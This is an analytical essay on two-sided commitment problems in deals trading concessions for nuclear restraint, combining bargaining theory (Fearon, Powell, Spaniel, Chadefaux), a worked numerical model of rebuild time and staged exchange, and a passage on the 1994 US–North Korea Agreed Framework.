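# Two-sided commitment problems in trading concessions for nuclear restraint

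## The bargain and the two promises it depends on

Over the past half-century, several governments have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, or to give up programmes already under way, in return for money, fuel, civilian technology, military protection or an end to economic sanctions. Usually a stronger state makes the offer to a weaker one that could build the weapon. A deal to forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would have much the same structure.

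The bargain appears to suit both sides. A weapons programme is expensive, takes years and may provoke an attack before it succeeds, so the weaker state should be willing to stop in return for concessions worth somewhat less to it than a bomb. The stronger state would rather make concessions than face a new nuclear power or fight a war to prevent one. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk on the theory of nuclear proliferation, Spaniel (2016) argues that a range of such settlements exists, and that the puzzle is why states still build the bomb.

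Nuclear restraint has no completion date. The weaker state promises not to build weapons this year or in any later year, and the stronger state promises to keep providing concessions, or at least not to punish the weaker state, for just as long. Each must act now on its guess about what the other will do later.

### Two reasonable fears

The stronger state fears that the weaker one will accept the concessions and build a weapon later. The government that signs may intend to comply, but it may lose office, or a neighbour may arm, and a weapon that seemed unnecessary at the signing comes to look prudent. Its engineers keep their knowledge, and the concessions leave the country with more resources for a second attempt. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a related problem in bargaining over territory and other sources of power, where a concession strengthens an adversary and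 so leads to further demands.

The weaker state fears that the concessions will stop once it can no longer build nuclear weapons. The stronger state would like to promise to continue them but, as Spaniel puts it, "will renege once proliferation is no longer an option". It makes the concessions to keep the weaker state from building, and that reason disappears once the weaker state has lost the means to build. A government that foresees this may prefer to build while it still can.

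The weaker state may have reason to doubt a promise even when the stronger state's leaders are sincere. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) examines why governments threatened over their nuclear programmes so often doubt the assurance that they will not be punished if they comply, which includes the promise to lift existing sanctions. One reason is that the leader who gives the assurance may lack the power to honour it. In 2017, for example, the US Congress restricted the president's ability to lift certain sanctions on Russia, so a president might have been unable to lift them in return for a Russian concession. A government that admits to past weapons work also risks revealing more than its adversary knew and prompting harsher demands.

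Disputes over other matters can also block the payment. Pauly recounts a 2023 prisoner deal in which Iran released five American detainees and the United States let $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue move to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. Before Iran had drawn on any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. By then Iran had already handed over the prisoners and could not take them back. The deal did not involve centrifuges, but a disarming state worries about the same order of events.

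### Why nobody can enforce the deal

A company that pays for goods and never receives them can sue, but governments have no equivalent remedy when another state breaks a nuclear bargain. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, and the stronger state in a nuclear bargain is often one of the five.

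In the standard account, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), war is costly, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is the commitment problem, which Fearon defines as a situation in which "mutually preferable bargains are unattainable" because at least one state would have an incentive to renege on the terms. No third party can stop a state from breaking the deal when it later stands to gain by doing so.

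Preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, is one of two mechanisms in the article that bear closely on nuclear bargains. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, since it would rather not fight while it is weak, but it cannot bind itself to that promise. The declining state therefore attacks early because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. Fearon stresses that it need not expect a later invasion. A stronger state watching a rival's nuclear programme grow is in the same position as the declining state.

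The weaker state's worry looks more like Finland's in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wished to avoid. The islands were themselves a source of bargaining power. So is a nuclear programme, and a state that gives one up negotiates the next round from a worse position. Fearon adds that this mechanism leads to war only when the parties cannot divide the transfer into small pieces, so that even the smallest feasible step shifts power abruptly. This is the theoretical case for staged exchange, in which the parties split a deal into steps so that neither risks much at any one of them.

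This problem differs from mistrust about facts. A government may suspect a hidden plant, or misjudge how badly its rival wants the bomb. Fearon treats such private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, as a separate cause of war. In his commitment problems, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly but distrust each other because of their situation. Inspectors can check a suspected plant, but they cannot check what a government will decide in ten years' time.

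Iraq in the 1990s shows how little inspections can achieve when the target doubts that its punishment will ever end. According to Pauly, Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the Gulf War and let inspectors in, but it never disclosed everything and tended to admit only what it thought its adversaries already knew. Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein chose defiance, telling his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

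Inspection affects commitment indirectly by giving warning of violations. If inspectors would notice a violation within weeks and a bomb would take a year to build, the stronger state has months to punish the violation. In the theory of Bas and Coe (2018), sanctions are enough to enforce a deal struck while a programme is rudimentary, but a deal struck when the programme is near success needs the threat of immediate conflict. The stronger state does the enforcing in both cases, and no inspectorate can give the weaker state similar warning of a policy change in Washington.

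### Materials, timelines and inspectors

The amount of warning depends on the technology. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. There are two ways to make it. One is to produce plutonium in a reactor's uranium fuel and then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The other is to enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235 and weapons material about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The same centrifuges can make both, and material at 20% or 60% needs relatively little further work to reach weapons grade.

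Inspectors use the "significant quantity" as a benchmark. It is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the figure allows for losses in manufacture and is not the critical mass of a weapon.

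Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A usable weapon takes longer, sometimes much longer, because the state must also shape the material into a core, build the explosive system that compresses it, and fit the result to a missile or aircraft. In May 2025, shortly before American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week. Estimates for the remaining steps, collected by the Congressional Research Service, ranged from several months (the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2023) to about a year (a State Department official in 2022). Published breakout figures also assume that a state uses its declared plants, but American analysts thought Iran was more likely to take a covert route.

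For a bargain, the more useful quantity is rebuild time, which is how long the weaker state would need to get the weapon from wherever the deal has left it. Rebuild time measures how much of the option to build remains. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes this capacity as a spectrum, with a uranium mine and a research reactor near the bottom, and large-scale enrichment, explosives expertise and suitable missiles near the top. A deal can move a state down the spectrum but seldom all the way, because the state keeps what it has learned. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits intended to keep breakout time at a year or more. State Department officials later judged that even a full return to those limits would leave breakout time at less than a year, since Iran had by then learned to run better centrifuges.

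The legal background is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which is itself a global bargain over restraint. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in the 1990s, which Scheinman (2021) counts among that decade's major successes. But any member may withdraw on three months' notice. Euronews, in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), reported a Tehran debate about withdrawal on 13 November. Ten days later Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported a statement by the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee that MPs would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leadership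 decided on it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, and the agency checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States and its allies largely make the protocol a condition of nuclear supply, but Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China press their customers to accept it.

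Even with the wider access, the agency cannot always confirm that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It could do so in 2024 for only 75 of the 137 states that had both kinds of agreement in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

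### What dismantling gives and takes away

Dismantling a nuclear programme reassures the stronger state because the weaker state would need longer to rebuild it. But it also removes the weaker state's means of making the stronger state keep its promises.

Agreements without a court normally survive because each side can stop cooperating if the other does. Fearon's later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models treaty enforcement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party could gain by cheating once but holds back because it expects to lose the other's cooperation afterwards. This requires both parties to remain able to retaliate. In an example from Fearon's earlier article, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead man cannot retaliate, so the prospect of many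 further rounds does not make the truce safe. Disarmament reduces a state's power to answer a broken promise rather than ending it, perhaps leaving only what the state can rebuild before the other side intervenes.

If the deal leaves a rebuild time of two months, the weaker state can respond quickly when the stronger state withholds a promised concession, but the stronger state is making concessions while its adversary remains two months from a bomb. With a rebuild time of ten years, the stronger state is more secure, but the weaker state's threat to resume its program carries little weight because the stronger state would have a decade to bomb the unfinished plant. The two sides' concessions also differ in how easily they can be reversed, since a government can reimpose sanctions by signing an order but cannot easily restore a reactor it has filled with concrete.

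Keeping a large nuclear programme doesn't solve the problem for the weaker state either. According to New Books Network's summary, Tristan Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) finds that a state gets the most from its nuclear capacity when it has just enough to make its threat to build a weapon believable. With much more than that, its promises of restraint lose credibility.

Spaniel's later book, also titled *Bargaining over the Bomb*, argues that deals that trade concessions for nuclear restraint can last despite apparent incentives to cheat. The formal models reach that result only under certain conditions, and an important one is that the weaker state does not expect to lose its ability to build nuclear weapons. A stronger state that breaks its word may also find it harder to persuade the next government it approaches, since would-be nuclear powers study what happened to their predecessors.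 Pauly describes concession as a gamble, which a government may reasonably take even on an imperfect assurance when the punishment for refusing looks bad enough.

### The five cases

The evidence below comes from five bargains. Four broke down: the Agreed Framework with North Korea (1994), the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine (1994), Libya's disarmament (2003) and the Iran deal (2015). The fifth, South Korea's restraint, rests on American protection and has lasted. Ukraine fits the simple description least well because it gave up Soviet weapons already on its soil.

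These cases are not a random sample, and they make such bargains look more fragile than they are. Pauly lists twenty-one attempts to stop a nuclear programme by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen produced a concession, and the list gives no end date for ten of those concessions. But the dates cover only the weaker state's restraint, and two of the ten cases are Libya and Ukraine, where that restraint held but the assurances given in return did not. Excluding those two leaves eight intact bargains, or seven if one thinks Iraq was also cheated.

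The list is also biased in the other direction. It omits the worst commitment problems, because a government that disbelieves an assurance from the start never signs. The five cases can therefore show how each promise fails and, in one instance, what has kept both going, but not how often a government that accepts such an offer will come to regret it.

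## A worked model of what each side can credibly promise

A long rebuild time makes the stronger state safer, but it also weakens the threat that keeps it making concessions. A small model with made-up numbers shows how far a deal can lengthen the rebuild time before the promise to keep making concessions stops being credible.

In each period, which could be a year, the two states divide benefits worth 1 in total, such as trade, influence or security. The weaker state gets w0 = 0.2 when it has neither a deal nor a weapon, and w1 = 0.6 once it has the weapon. Under a deal it gets a concession x. For simplicity, x is everything the weaker state receives in that period, so x = 0.2 would give it nothing extra for its restraint. The stronger state gets the rest.

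Building the weapon costs the weaker state k = 1 at the outset and takes n periods (the rebuild time), during which the state still receives only w0. Both states have a discount factor of d = 0.9, so a benefit next period is worth 0.9 times the same benefit today, and a benefit two periods away is worth 0.81 times as much. An income of x in every period for ever is therefore worth x/(1 − d) = 10x today.

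Suppose at first that neither state can cheat undetected. If the weaker state starts to build nuclear weapons, the stronger one stops making concessions in the same period. If the concessions stop, the weaker state starts to build, provided that the benefits of building outweigh the drawbacks.

### The lowest and highest workable concession

The weaker state will comply as long as the deal is worth at least as much to it as building. If it builds, it gets w0 in every period, plus an extra w1 − w0 in each period once the weapon is ready, n periods from now. After subtracting the cost, building is worth

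[w0 + d^n(w1 − w0)]/(1 − d) − k

Compliance is worth x/(1 − d). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − d shows that the weaker state complies when

x ≥ w0 + d^n(w1 − w0) − (1 − d)k

For a state that could build the weapon in one period, the right-hand side, which is the lowest acceptable concession, is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.46. For a state that needs five periods, it falls to 0.336 because the weapon's benefits are further off (d^5 is about 0.59).

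The stronger state keeps 1 − x in each period for as long as it pays. If it stops, it keeps 1 − w0 for n periods while the weaker state builds, and 1 − w1 from then on. Stopping saves money in the short run and costs more later. Spread evenly over time, it leaves the stronger state with 1 − w0 − d^n(w1 − w0) per period, so it goes on paying when

x ≤ w0 + d^n(w1 − w0)

The highest credible concession is therefore 0.56 when n = 1 and 0.436 when n = 5. Both limits fall as the rebuild time grows.

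| Rebuild time (periods) | Value of building now | Lowest concession the weaker state accepts | Highest concession the stronger state keeps paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.600 | 0.460 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 3.916 | 0.392 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 3.362 | 0.336 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 2.395 | 0.239 | 0.339 |
| 13 | 2.017 | 0.202 | 0.302 |
| 14 | 1.915 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Up to thirteen periods, the limits differ by (1 − d)k, or 0.1 per period. This is the cost of the weapons programme spread over time, and it is all that the two states save by making a deal. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, identifies the same surplus in a more general game with no fixed end. If the stronger state drops its concessions, the weaker one starts building weapons, and there is no longer a saving to share. The concessions can therefore last even though no court enforces them.

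This reasoning fails in the last row of the table. With a rebuild time of fourteen periods, building is worth 1.915 to the weaker state, while living on 0.2 for ever is worth 2, so it would not build even if the payments stopped. The stronger state knows this, so it no longer has to worry about rebuilding, but it also has no reason to keep paying. The highest credible concession therefore drops from 0.302 to 0.2, which is no payment at all.

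Spaniel finds that the stronger state offers concessions only in a middle range of cases. If preventive war is a credible threat, or if the cost of building is prohibitive, the weaker state does not build and the stronger state has no need to offer anything. In the remaining cases, the weaker state would build if it received no concessions, so the stronger state offers them immediately and the weaker state accepts.

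If the cost of building, k, were 2 instead of 1, the lowest acceptable concession at n = 1 would fall to 0.36 while the highest credible one stayed at 0.56, doubling the room for a deal. But the weaker state would lose its leverage sooner, because building would stop being worthwhile at seven periods instead of fourteen. In the 2016 talk, Spaniel claims that a more expensive nuclear option sometimes even benefits the weaker state. The talk also describes cases in which the stronger state, unsure what it faces, makes an offer that may be refused. A higher cost presumably helps the weaker state in those cases by making a deal more likely.

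### What secrecy costs

Now suppose that the stronger state cannot see the weaker one building until the weapon is ready. With n = 1, the weaker state can collect x for one more period while it builds. Cheating is then worth x − k + d × w1/(1 − d), and setting this against x/(1 − d) gives a new condition for compliance:

x ≥ w1 − (1 − d)k/d

The lowest acceptable concession rises from 0.46 to 0.489. The highest credible one stays at 0.56, because secret building doesn't change what the stronger state loses by stopping. The range of possible agreements therefore shrinks by more than a quarter.

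Longer projects do more damage if they stay hidden throughout. A state that could build for five periods while still receiving its concession would need at least 0.431 to comply, and the most the other side could credibly promise is 0.436. A deal is still possible, but a small misjudgement by either side would make it fail. Besides catching cheats, inspectors therefore lower the concession needed to prevent a violation, because they shorten the time a state can benefit from one.

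### Who goes first

So far the rebuild time has stayed fixed, but most nuclear bargains are meant to lengthen it by having the weaker state shut plants or ship material abroad. Suppose the weaker state starts at n = 1 and the stronger one wants it to dismantle enough to reach n = 5.

Building at once is worth 4.6 to the weaker state. After dismantling, the highest credible concession is 0.436 per period, worth 4.362 in total. The stronger state would have to pay the shortfall of 0.238 as a lump sum. If it used its improved position to bargain the concession down to the minimum of 0.336, the shortfall would be 1.238.

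Both states would gain from the full exchange if the lump sum were slightly above 0.238. The stronger state would give up benefits worth a little more than 4.6 over time, whereas it would lose 5.6 if its neighbour had nuclear weapons. But the lump sum has to come before or after the dismantling, and in either order the state that moves second cannot credibly promise to do its part.

If the stronger state pays first, the weaker one has the money and can still build in one period. Building is worth 4.6 to it, while dismantling brings concessions worth 4.362, so it builds. If the weaker state dismantles first, its only remaining threat is a five-period programme. That threat is just enough to secure the concessions of 0.436 per period but not the lump sum, so the stronger state withholds the lump sum. Because each government can work this out in advance, neither moves first.

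The two states could avoid the trap by leaving the programme as it is. At n = 1 a concession of 0.46 is acceptable and credible, and in the bare model the stronger state gives up no more than it would in the exchange. The case for dismantling rests on risks the model leaves out. A stronger state that fears a hidden plant, or a new and hostile government next door, wants more than one period to respond.

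Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. A party whose power is about to grow can credibly promise its rival only what is left after subtracting what it could later secure by force. If the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus from a peaceful settlement, the largest credible promise is too small and bargaining breaks down. In a disarmament deal, the stronger state is the one whose power grows. Here, dismantling cuts the value of the weaker state's option to build from 4.6 to 3.362, a fall of 1.238, while the surplus is only the building cost of 1 that the two states save. The difference, 0.238, is the lump sum that neither order of payment can deliver.

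Powell developed the condition mainly to explain wars, and argues that a single mechanism underlies preventive war, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory. For a disarming state, the equivalent of preventive war is building a nuclear weapon while it still can.

A weaker state is in the worst position if it expects to be unable to build from the next period onward, perhaps because its rival is about to acquire the means to destroy any new plant. Compliance would then bring it x now and 0.2 per period afterwards, worth x + 1.8 in all. To match the 4.6 from building, it would need 2.8 immediately, nearly three times the total the two states have to divide in one period. Spaniel's talk predicts that states in this situation build despite the range of settlements open to them.

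### Smaller steps

Staged exchange can remove the trap. Suppose the weaker state first dismantles enough to raise its rebuild time from one period to three. The stronger state then pays it 0.674 for one period, which is the usual 0.436 plus the missing 0.238. Next, the weaker state dismantles more, raising its rebuild time to five periods, and receives 0.436 per period from then on. At the outset, the sequence is worth 4.6 to the weaker state, and raising the 0.674 payment slightly would make it strictly better than building.

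Neither side gains by stopping halfway. If the stronger state withheld the 0.674 payment, the weaker one would build from three periods away and end up with benefits worth 4.916 at the stronger state's expense, compared with 4.6 if the deal continued. If the weaker state took the payment and refused to dismantle further, its payments would stop, and building would then be worth 3.916 to it, less than the 4.362 on offer. The exchange works in two steps because they reduce the value of the option to build by 0.684 and 0.554, each less than the surplus of 1, while a single step would reduce it by 1.238, which is more than the surplus.

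This is a simple version of a result that Fearon (1996) proved for territory in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states divide a stretch of land in each period, and the land each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next. Fearon shows that the state losing ground will concede rather than fight at once, even though every concession weakens it for the next round. This holds if neither government likes gambling for its own sake, the land can be divided into pieces of any size, and the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands. Under these conditions, the demanding state can always find a slice small enough that the other state prefers conceding it to fighting.

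In Fearon's simplest case, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The state that gives way concedes c(1 − d)² of the land in each period, where c is its cost of war and d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, it concedes 0.01c per period. If the land had no effect on military power, it would concede 0.1c all at once. Fear of later demands therefore cuts its first concession to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but does not lead it to fight.

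A peaceful sequence of concessions can still end badly for the state making them. In the simplest case, it gives up slices of land until none is left. More generally, the outcome depends on how strongly a change in territory affects the odds of victory. If the effect is weak, the concessions lead towards a stable and roughly equal division. If it is strong, the state that starts out behind loses everything, or nearly everything, in small steps, each of which it preferred to war. The same could happen to a state dismantling its nuclear programme. Staging protects it against losing everything in one broken exchange, but does not guarantee that the terms will still look good at the end.

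The last step is the hardest if it ends the option to build. Before then, the weaker state can count on being paid because it can still threaten to build, and it gains from dismantling because more payments will follow. After the last step, it has no threat left and no further payments to expect. In the example, a weaker state that moves from thirteen periods to fourteen gives up an option worth 2.017 and is left with 0.2 per period, worth 2. It needs only 0.017 in compensation, but no order of payment can secure it. There is no longer any surplus to share, because a state that would not build anyway saves nothing by promising not to.

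The amount would shrink towards zero with even smaller steps, but real programmes cannot be divided so finely. A state may have one reprocessing plant or a single stockpile of enriched uranium, and shipping the stockpile abroad could take the country from five periods to more than fourteen. The uncovered loss would then be 1.362. One answer is to stop before the last step, leaving the weaker state with a small option to build and a matching payment. The stronger state may find it politically hard to present this as disarmament.

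Fearon also shows that abrupt shifts in power can lead to war. If crossing a river or holding a mountain pass gives a state a sudden military advantage, its rival may prefer war to conceding even a small piece of ground there. The same is true when the parties can divide the land only into pieces of a fixed minimum size. However small that minimum is, a state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than concede one piece to a dissatisfied rival, because losing even one piece abruptly worsens its military odds and weakens it in later bargaining.

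### When governments change

The leader who signs a staged deal may leave office before it is completed. Suppose that in each period after the first, there is a 10% chance that a successor in the stronger state stops making the agreed concessions, even though stopping is against that state's interests.

If the weaker state can still rebuild in one period, the risk that payments will stop doesn't leave it worse off. When they stop, it builds, and building is worth 4.6, as it was on the day it signed. So the lowest concession it will accept stays at 0.46.

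If the weaker state has dismantled to five periods, building is worth only 3.362 when the payments stop. Let V be the value of the deal to a state in this position. It receives x now, and in the next period it has a 90% chance of still holding a deal worth V and a 10% chance of having to build from five periods away:

V = x + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 3.362)

The weaker state will dismantle only if V is at least 4.6, which requires a concession of 0.571 per period. The stronger state can credibly promise no more than 0.436. An upfront concession that makes up the difference would now have to be 0.712, three times as large as before, and it could still be abused in the same way.

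The risk also makes the two-step exchange fail. With a concession of 0.436, the position after the final step is worth 3.888 to the weaker state, slightly less than the 3.916 it could get by building from three periods away. It would therefore take the payment of 0.674 and then refuse to continue. The steps would at least have to be smaller, which means more steps and perhaps more elections before the exchange is complete.

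These results support the weaker state's usual demand to keep some of its nuclear facilities. A remaining programme insures it against a change of government abroad, and the less it trusts the other government's successors, the more of the programme it will want to keep. But the weaker state's own leadership can also change. If a future leader might want the bomb whatever the consequences, it is risky to leave the country with a programme one period from completion.

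### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011) argues in *Bargaining over power* that states negotiate over the sources of their power all the time, whereas earlier theories of preventive war usually treated a rising state's growth as fixed. In 1922, for example, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, and the United States scrapped warships it was still building. A rising state that gives up weapons or withdraws troops from a border makes a promise it cannot easily break, because it has changed what it can do later.

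Chadefaux proves this in a two-period model. When states can bargain only over territory, a large and rapid shift in power leads to war. When they can also divide the military resources that decide who would win, war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would have been. On this account, dismantling solves the commitment problem because no one has to trust the weaker state with the power it has given up.

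The proof requires a capability that the parties can divide as finely as they like, and Chadefaux mentions that a state's first nuclear weapon may not be divisible. If it isn't, the rising state must choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that it leaves the state exposed and dependent on its rival's promise. In the example above, if the only possible rebuild times were one period and fourteen, a weaker state that disarmed would exchange an option worth 4.6 for an income worth 2 and would have no way to collect the remaining 2.6.

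Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Two states disputing something indivisible could draw lots for it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser would have a strong reason to ignore the result. By the same reasoning, a nuclear programme that cannot be divided still leaves room for a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but nobody can enforce it.

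The two governments may also differ in patience. Suppose the stronger state has a discount factor of 0.8, perhaps because its leaders think mainly about the next election, while the weaker state's remains 0.9. With a rebuild time of one period, the stronger state can still credibly promise up to 0.52, which is above the minimum of 0.46 that the weaker state requires. With a rebuild time of five periods, the most it can credibly promise falls to 0.331, just below the required 0.336. The danger created by stopping the concessions is then too distant to deter an impatient government from stopping them, so no deal is possible, even if neither side asks for a lump sum.

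Chadefaux finds a similar effect in a version of the model where the benefits that states divide are also a source of power, as territory often is. Peace is hardest to keep when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, assuming autocrats are more patient, but warns that nobody can observe a government's discount rate directly. An autocracy that disarms in exchange for a democracy's promises fits that description, because disarming raises the democracy's relative power. The evidence that autocrats are more patient is thin, however, and one who fears a coup next year may be less patient than any democratic leader.

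### War, waiting and hidden motives

In the worked example, the stronger state can only make concessions or stop making them. In reality, it could also attack, so the weaker state's threat to resume building may be worthless well before the fourteenth period, which would lower the highest credible concession.

Theories of nuclear bargaining disagree about what the threat of conflict does to a deal. In Spaniel's theory, a credible threat of preventive war makes concessions unnecessary. Bas and Coe conclude that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. On their account, the parties usually settle early or late in a programme, and late deals have to be more generous. This last point matches the table, where the lowest acceptable concession rises from 0.336 to 0.46 as the rebuild time falls from five periods to one.

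Growing concessions also give the weaker state a reason to wait. The example leaves this out because the parties bargain from a fixed starting point. Bas and Coe show that a state expecting a generous late offer will refuse a modest early one and continue its programme. They report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes supports these predictions. If so, a stronger state that becomes known for generous last-minute offers will have fewer of its early offers accepted.

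The example also assumes that each government knows what the other wants. Benson and Wen (2011), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, study a stronger state that cannot tell whether a government badly wants the bomb or has little use for it. Suppose a government valued having the weapon at 0.8 per period instead of 0.6, because of prestige that did its rival no extra harm. With a rebuild time of one period, it would require a concession of 0.64, more than the 0.56 that the stronger state could credibly promise. A government that valued the weapon at only 0.6 would accept 0.46, but would have a reason to pretend that it wanted the weapon more. Benson and Wen find that inducements can sometimes still work, but the stronger state may concede more than it needs to or have its offer refused.

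A stronger state can also break its promise while it keeps paying, by making new demands or punishing the weaker state over something else. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats doubt about whether threats depend on the target's conduct as a commitment problem in its own right. In the example, such doubt would make the deal worth less to the weaker state in every period, so that state would require a larger concession. Any loss it suffers from letting inspectors in would have the same effect.

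Finally, the rebuild time may fall after the deal is made, as engineers learn and equipment improves. If it fell from five periods to three, the minimum concession would rise to 0.392, and a concession of 0.35 that had suited both states would no longer be enough. The weaker state would then have a reason to build even though nobody had broken the agreement, and the stronger state would have to decide whether a request for more money was blackmail.

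## North Korea and the Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2003

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It was a staged exchange that would have taken about a decade to complete. The deal froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but it collapsed over a few months at the end of 2002, before either side had taken its most difficult steps.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted inspectors only in 1992, and the IAEA soon found discrepancies in its account of past plutonium production. When the agency demanded access to two more sites in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended that decision once talks with the United States began. In the spring of 1994 it started unloading spent fuel from its small working reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The Clinton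 administration reportedly made detailed plans to bomb the complex, although senior officials assumed that this would start a war (Pollack 2003, *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*). In June the former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the nuclear programme in return for new talks. Kim died that summer, and his son Kim Jong Il took over the negotiations.

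### The order of the steps

North Korea agreed to stop its working reactor and its reprocessing plant, and to halt construction of two much larger reactors. The United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to make up for the lost energy. It would also organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, are less suited to making weapons material than North Korea's graphite-moderated ones. The United States also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both governments promised to reduce trade barriers and eventually exchange ambassadors.

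Atomic Archive's copy of the *Agreed Framework* (1994) gives most of the sequence. Pollack adds the timing for the spent fuel.

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Reduces trade barriers | Reduce trade barriers and begin oil deliveries |
| Reactor contract signed | Allows routine inspections at sites outside the freeze | Begin the reactor project |
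| Significant portion of the project built | Accounts for its past plutonium and complies fully with safeguards | Deliver key nuclear components only after this |
| Nuclear components begin to arrive | Lets its spent fuel leave the country | Continue building |
| Project complete | Finishes dismantling its old reactors and related plants | Hand over two working reactors |

This order limited the United States' risk of providing benefits and being cheated. The freeze came first, inspectors stayed to monitor it, and the consortium could withhold the reactors' nuclear parts until North Korea had accounted for its past nuclear activities. The order also limited North Korea's risk of disarming and then losing the benefits, because the old reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods would remain in the country for years. In the worked model's terms, North Korea kept a short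 rebuild time while the large payments were outstanding.

The freeze mattered more for the reactors North Korea was building than for the one it had. The working reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. The two unfinished ones would have made about 275 kilograms a year, enough by Pollack's estimate for more than forty weapons. The American worst-case estimate of the plutonium North Korea had already hidden was about 8.5 kilograms, according to Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015). That was enough for one or possibly two bombs, but the true amount might have been a few grams. The agreement postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had hidden in exchange for an immediate freeze on all three reactors.

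The concessions to North Korea were less well suited to a staged exchange. Oil can be delivered in shipments, and either side can respond if one fails to arrive. A reactor produces no electricity until it is finished, so North Korea would get very little from the largest concession for most of a decade, while the United States benefited from the freeze every day. North Korea would also have to take several large steps in the last few years of the project, revealing its nuclear history, giving up the spent fuel and then demolishing its plants.

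North Korea would still have depended on the other side after the reactors were completed. The supply contract committed the consortium to provide only the first load of fuel for each reactor and to help North Korea find more. It did not cover the electricity grid improvements that the reactors needed to run effectively. Wit (1999), in *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*, put the cost of these improvements at $300 million to $700 million and noted that American law still required the United States to oppose international loans to North Korea. Wit was the State Department's coordinator for the agreement and was arguing for its survival.

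### A promise subject to Congress

North Korea worried from the start that American interest would fade once other countries took over the project. To reassure North Korea, Clinton (1994) sent Kim Jong Il a *Letter of Assurances* promising to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If the arrangements failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would seek to provide both from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress".

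Less than three weeks later, the Republican Party won control of Congress, and with it control of US funding for the deal. Many Republicans thought the deal was keeping Kim's government alive. The administration had also weakened its own position. Quinones (2006), a former State Department official who took part in the early talks, recalls in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* that the chief negotiator, Robert Gallucci, told Congress in November 1994 that South Korea and Japan would pay. Congress held the administration to this and approved only relatively small sums. The two allies resented Washington's assumption that they would cover 90% of the cost of the reactors.

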